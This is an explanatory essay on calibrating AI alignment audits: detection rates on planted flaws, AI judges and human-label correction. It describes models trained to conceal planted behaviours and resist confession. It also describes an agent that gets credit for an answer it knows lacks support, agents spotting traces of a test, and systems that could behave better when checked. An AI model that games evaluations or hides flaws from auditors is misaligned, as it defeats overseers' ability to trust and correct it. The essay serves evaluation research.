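The first two rows cover all four versions of the model. The extra tool was a set of conversations that another auditing program had held with the model, which helped with one behaviour but distracted the investigator from the other. The last two rows cover only the version that was trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession.

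The investigator's success rate also varied with how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained like those in the last two rows, but in only 22.2 per cent of runs on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

The investigator always made ten guesses, even when it had found nothing, so these figures do not measure how often it would report a flaw in a model that has none, which an evaluator also needs to know.

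### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a flaw, and that a test wrongly fails 5 per cent of the 900 sound ones. Then 855 sound models pass. The number of flawed models that pass with them depends on the share of flaws that the test catches:

| Flaws caught | Flawed models that pass | Chance that a passing model is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 40 | 4.5% |
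| 20% | 80 | 8.6% |

If a model has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed before the test, passing a test that catches 99 per cent of flaws almost eliminates that chance, while passing one that catches 20 per cent barely changes it. If evaluators measure a detection rate of 60 per cent on planted flaws, but the test catches only 20 per cent of natural ones, they will estimate a passing model's chance of being flawed at 4.5 per cent when it is actually 8.6 per cent.

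The detection rate is itself uncertain. If a test catches 12 of 20 planted flaws, the 95 per cent interval for its true rate runs from about 36 to 81 per cent, so the chance of a flaw after a pass lies between 2.2 and 7.0 per cent. To show that a test catches at least 99 per cent of flaws, it would have to catch about 300 different flaws without a miss. *AuditBench* has 14 behaviours, and running the investigator more often on the same 14 would provide little evidence of how well it detects others.

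Detection also depends on how often a flawed model misbehaves. Suppose evaluators read 50 conversations and recognise every instance of misbehaviour. They have a 92 per cent chance of catching a model that misbehaves in one conversation in 20, but only a 12 per cent chance if it misbehaves in one in 400. The lower rate is roughly what OpenAI found for serious misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding work. Evaluators would need to read about 1,200 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the rarer fault. They can plant the same flaw at several strengths to find the weakest version that their test detects reliably.

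*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) explains why it is useful to know an audit's detection rate. If an audit finds six faults and is known to catch 60 per cent of such faults, the best estimate is that there are ten. If the detection rate is unknown, the audit shows only that there are at least six.

### Testing AI judges with known cases

Many evaluations use an AI judge to decide whether an answer is acceptable, and researchers can test the judge on known cases too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes such a test of a judge that scores alignment from 0 to 100. The judge gave a known misaligned example 0 and a known aligned one 95. It then classed 24 per cent of the answers from a published flawed model as misaligned, above the 15 per cent the researchers required before continuing. It classed none of 400 answers from an unmodified model as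 misaligned, so its false-alarm rate on such answers is probably below 0.75 per cent.

A judge may do well on such clear cases and still miss a small error in a plausible report. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, gave ChatGPT a correct report of a chemistry experiment and five versions with deliberate errors. When asked for a neutral evaluation, the chatbot noticed three of the five errors. It found the other two after the user said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. But it also raised speculative concerns about the correct report, so such concerns alone were weak evidence of an error. In one case it recognised a mistake in the units but kept a conclusion that depended on it. Six conversations are far too few to estimate a detection rate, since three out of five is compatible with a rate anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent.

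In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) altered the data for 18 questions from a benchmark in which AI agents analyse gene activity in single cells. For each question, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the official answer and another in which the evidence supported a different answer. Using a statistic they had chosen in advance, they confirmed that each edit had worked.

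Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with the original data, and 83 per cent with no data. After Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the agents still received 77 per cent of the benchmark's credit. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the data, chose that gene anyway as "the only option left", and got full marks. AI judges could also reward answers that ignored the change to the data. Only 41 per cent of the agents' answers were correct on the original data and also responded properly to both kinds of edit.

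The judges had the original answer key and were not told that the data had changed. A judge that relied on the key could therefore make this mistake even if it understood the analysis. But benchmarks also give their judges a key, so the weakness would matter in normal use. Specifically asking a judge to check whether the answer followed from the data helped with some failures but was not enough on its own.

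Zhang and Li also prove, by the same reasoning as in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, that no evaluator who sees only one run on the original data can tell whether the answer came from the data. With a data file, however, the researcher can easily remedy this by changing the file and running the agent again.

The edits also exposed errors in the benchmark. Zhang and Li found 22 questions that could be answered by calculating a statistic from the supplied data, and the data did not support the official answer to four of them.

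### Correcting a judge with human labels

Even a judge with a known bias can be useful if people measure the bias on a random sample of its decisions. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 answers and accepts 80 per cent of them. People then label 400 of the answers, chosen at random. They reject 48 that the judge accepted and accept 8 that it rejected. In this sample the judge's acceptance rate is too high by 40 answers in 400, or 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 70 per cent. With 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the calculation is

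corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Here it gives an estimate of 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus about 3.6 points. The 400 human labels alone would give an interval of plus or minus 4.5 points, so the judge's decisions add some precision. The judge's decisions alone would give a narrower interval, plus or minus 0.8 points, but it would be centred on the wrong figure.

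Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that an LLM judge's uncorrected scores can mislead even when the judge agrees closely with people. Suppose two AI systems are equally good, but a judge accepts 80 per cent of one system's answers and 82 per cent of the other's because it slightly prefers long answers. With 10,000 answers from each system, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in 10,000, so it would look like a solid finding. For many measures of agreement, the risk of false findings in Arawjo's simulations was highest when the judge and the human raters agreed almost perfectly.

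The correction does not require knowing beforehand that the judge is good. A worse judge makes the interval wider but not misleading. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and the judge in the example just qualifies at 0.43. Arawjo's software does not calculate an interval from fewer than 15 human labels.

The interval is valid only if people label a random sample of answers. If they label only the easiest answers, or an AI system can tell which answers they will check and behaves better on those, the correction will be wrong. The labels also go out of date if a developer trains the system against the corrected judge.

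The interval covers the share of answers that these labellers would accept. If they would accept a subtle falsehood in 5 per cent of the answers, the corrected rate counts those answers as good, and more labels from the same people will not change that. The method ends the chain of checking with the labellers by treating them as correct by definition, but it does not establish what their labels measure.

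### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A detection rate is useful only if natural flaws are about as easy to find as planted ones. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method affects detection. They used seven training methods to give small language models harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion, and adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often in each version. Tools that read the models' internal activity still found the habit much more easily in some versions than in others.

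Mixing the habit into an ordinary stage of the model's original training, which is probably closer to how natural flaws arise, often made it harder to find. The habit was usually much harder to find in models that had learned it from another model's answers. High detection rates on conventional model organisms may therefore be too optimistic.

Tests on planted flaws can also make a tool look worse than it is, because planting a flaw may damage the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compare two models that gave false baking advice equally often. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. Across 19 models from the same collection, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge.

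This weakens an argument in *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of models with simple planted decision rules. The argument is that tools that do poorly in this easy setting are unlikely to succeed on real flaws. But when Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method, the tool's results tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most general ability. The damage from the original training may have caused some of the tool's earlier failures.

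Attempts to plant a flaw may not always fully succeed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 *AuditBench* models against an unmodified model, Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only seven passed. If the other six had no real flaw, a perfect test would find flaws in only seven of the 13 models, and its detection rate would appear to be 54 per cent. The main *AuditBench* results came from larger models, all of which showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

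Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which will most resemble future systems. A cautious evaluator could use the lowest detection rate in the set. In the earlier example, using the 22.2 per cent rate from the hardest *AuditBench* group would make the chance of a flaw after a pass 8.3 per cent. But natural flaws might be harder to find than any planted so far, so even the lowest rate could be too high. Developers can also test their methods on natural flaws that they discovered later, as OpenAI did when it simulated GPT-5.5. This avoids artificial flaws but includes only natural ones that someone eventually noticed.

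### When the system can model the test

A capable system might work out how an evaluation operates and avoid whatever it looks for. Even an agent that doesn't intend to deceive may pick up unexpected clues. While Zhang and Li were developing their test, one agent noticed a file name left in a file's header and realized that they had swapped some data. They had to remove such traces.

One reply is that calibration tests the evaluation, so evaluators can do it on other models, where the new system can't detect or interfere with it. But the detection rate measured there may not apply to the new system, and it could fall as systems improve. Suppose the number of faults in a set of systems doubles from 10 to 20 while the detection rate falls from 60 to 30 per cent. The audit will find six faults both times, so its results won't show the increase.

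Evaluators can partly prepare for this by training a model to pass the evaluation while misbehaving elsewhere. If they succeed, they know the evaluation can be fooled. *AuditBench* did a limited version of this by training models not to confess, and the stronger form of that training made the behaviours harder to find. A failed attempt would be more reassuring, but it would show only that these researchers could not fool the evaluation with this training method.

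### Who decides what counts as a flaw

The builder of a model organism also decides which behaviours to plant and call flaws. One of the 14 in *AuditBench* is flattering the user "in a sensible and appropriate way", which some users might like. Another is caring strongly about animals and withholding information from people who might harm them, which some people would admire. The investigator may also find a real fault that the original Llama already had, and get no credit because nobody planted it. The detection rate therefore measures how well the investigator finds the behaviours the builder planted.

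Publishing the list lets other people object to it, and builders can choose behaviours that hardly anyone would defend. *AuditBench* includes models that make a program appear to work by writing the expected test results into it, and models that invent citations, which a person can check just by looking them up.

This suggests ending the chain of checking at cases simple enough that people can trust their own judgement. That works for simple cases, because two people who look for an invented article will both fail to find it and won't need a third to confirm the result. But evaluators most need help with complicated cases, such as whether an AI system has subtly sabotaged a long research project. Success with invented citations is weak evidence that a test can detect sabotage.

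Planting flaws can give evaluators known answers in cases that people could not judge by inspection. A programmer who puts a bug into a million lines of code knows where it is, even if no reviewer could be sure of finding it. Similarly, a builder who trains a model to sabotage research knows that it has this flaw, provided the builder can make the model sabotage research in a simple situation where the sabotage is obvious. But builders can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

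### What a metrology of AI would need

Some researchers want to turn these practices into a science of measurement. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, says that current measurements of AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It calls for better quantitative methods, so that evaluators can compare systems reliably and developers can use smaller safety margins. It also says that, ideally, evaluators would have no direct access to a model's parameters and developers would not know exactly which tests the evaluators run.

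Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different kind of measurement for each level of an AI system. Engineers can already measure the energy use of hardware, the lowest level, in units traceable to international standards. Perrier would estimate properties at the highest level, such as alignment with human values, from patterns of behaviour, much as psychologists estimate personality traits.

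Perrier wants researchers to establish what kind of scale each property allows before they calculate with it. Energy use has a true zero, so one system can use twice as much as another. Ranking systems by alignment does not justify saying that one is twice as aligned as another. Even a single ranking may be impossible if one system is more honest and another follows instructions better. Perrier adds that measurement normally assumes a fairly stable object, but further training can change an AI system.

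Several parts of such a science already exist. Anyone can download the *AuditBench* models and use them as shared references. Other groups have started checking published model organisms independently, much as the BIPM compares kilograms from different laboratories. Free software can correct AI judges and calculate their uncertainty. According to Arawjo, NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute have proposed guidelines under which evaluators would report confidence intervals and reduce the errors of AI judges. But only 16 per cent of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

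An evaluator could therefore issue something like a calibration certificate today, listing the detection rate for each planted flaw, the false-alarm rate on models believed to be sound, and the uncertainty of each rate. But the evaluator could not trace the results to a shared unit of alignment, because there isn't one, or give a detection rate for flaws nobody has thought to plant.
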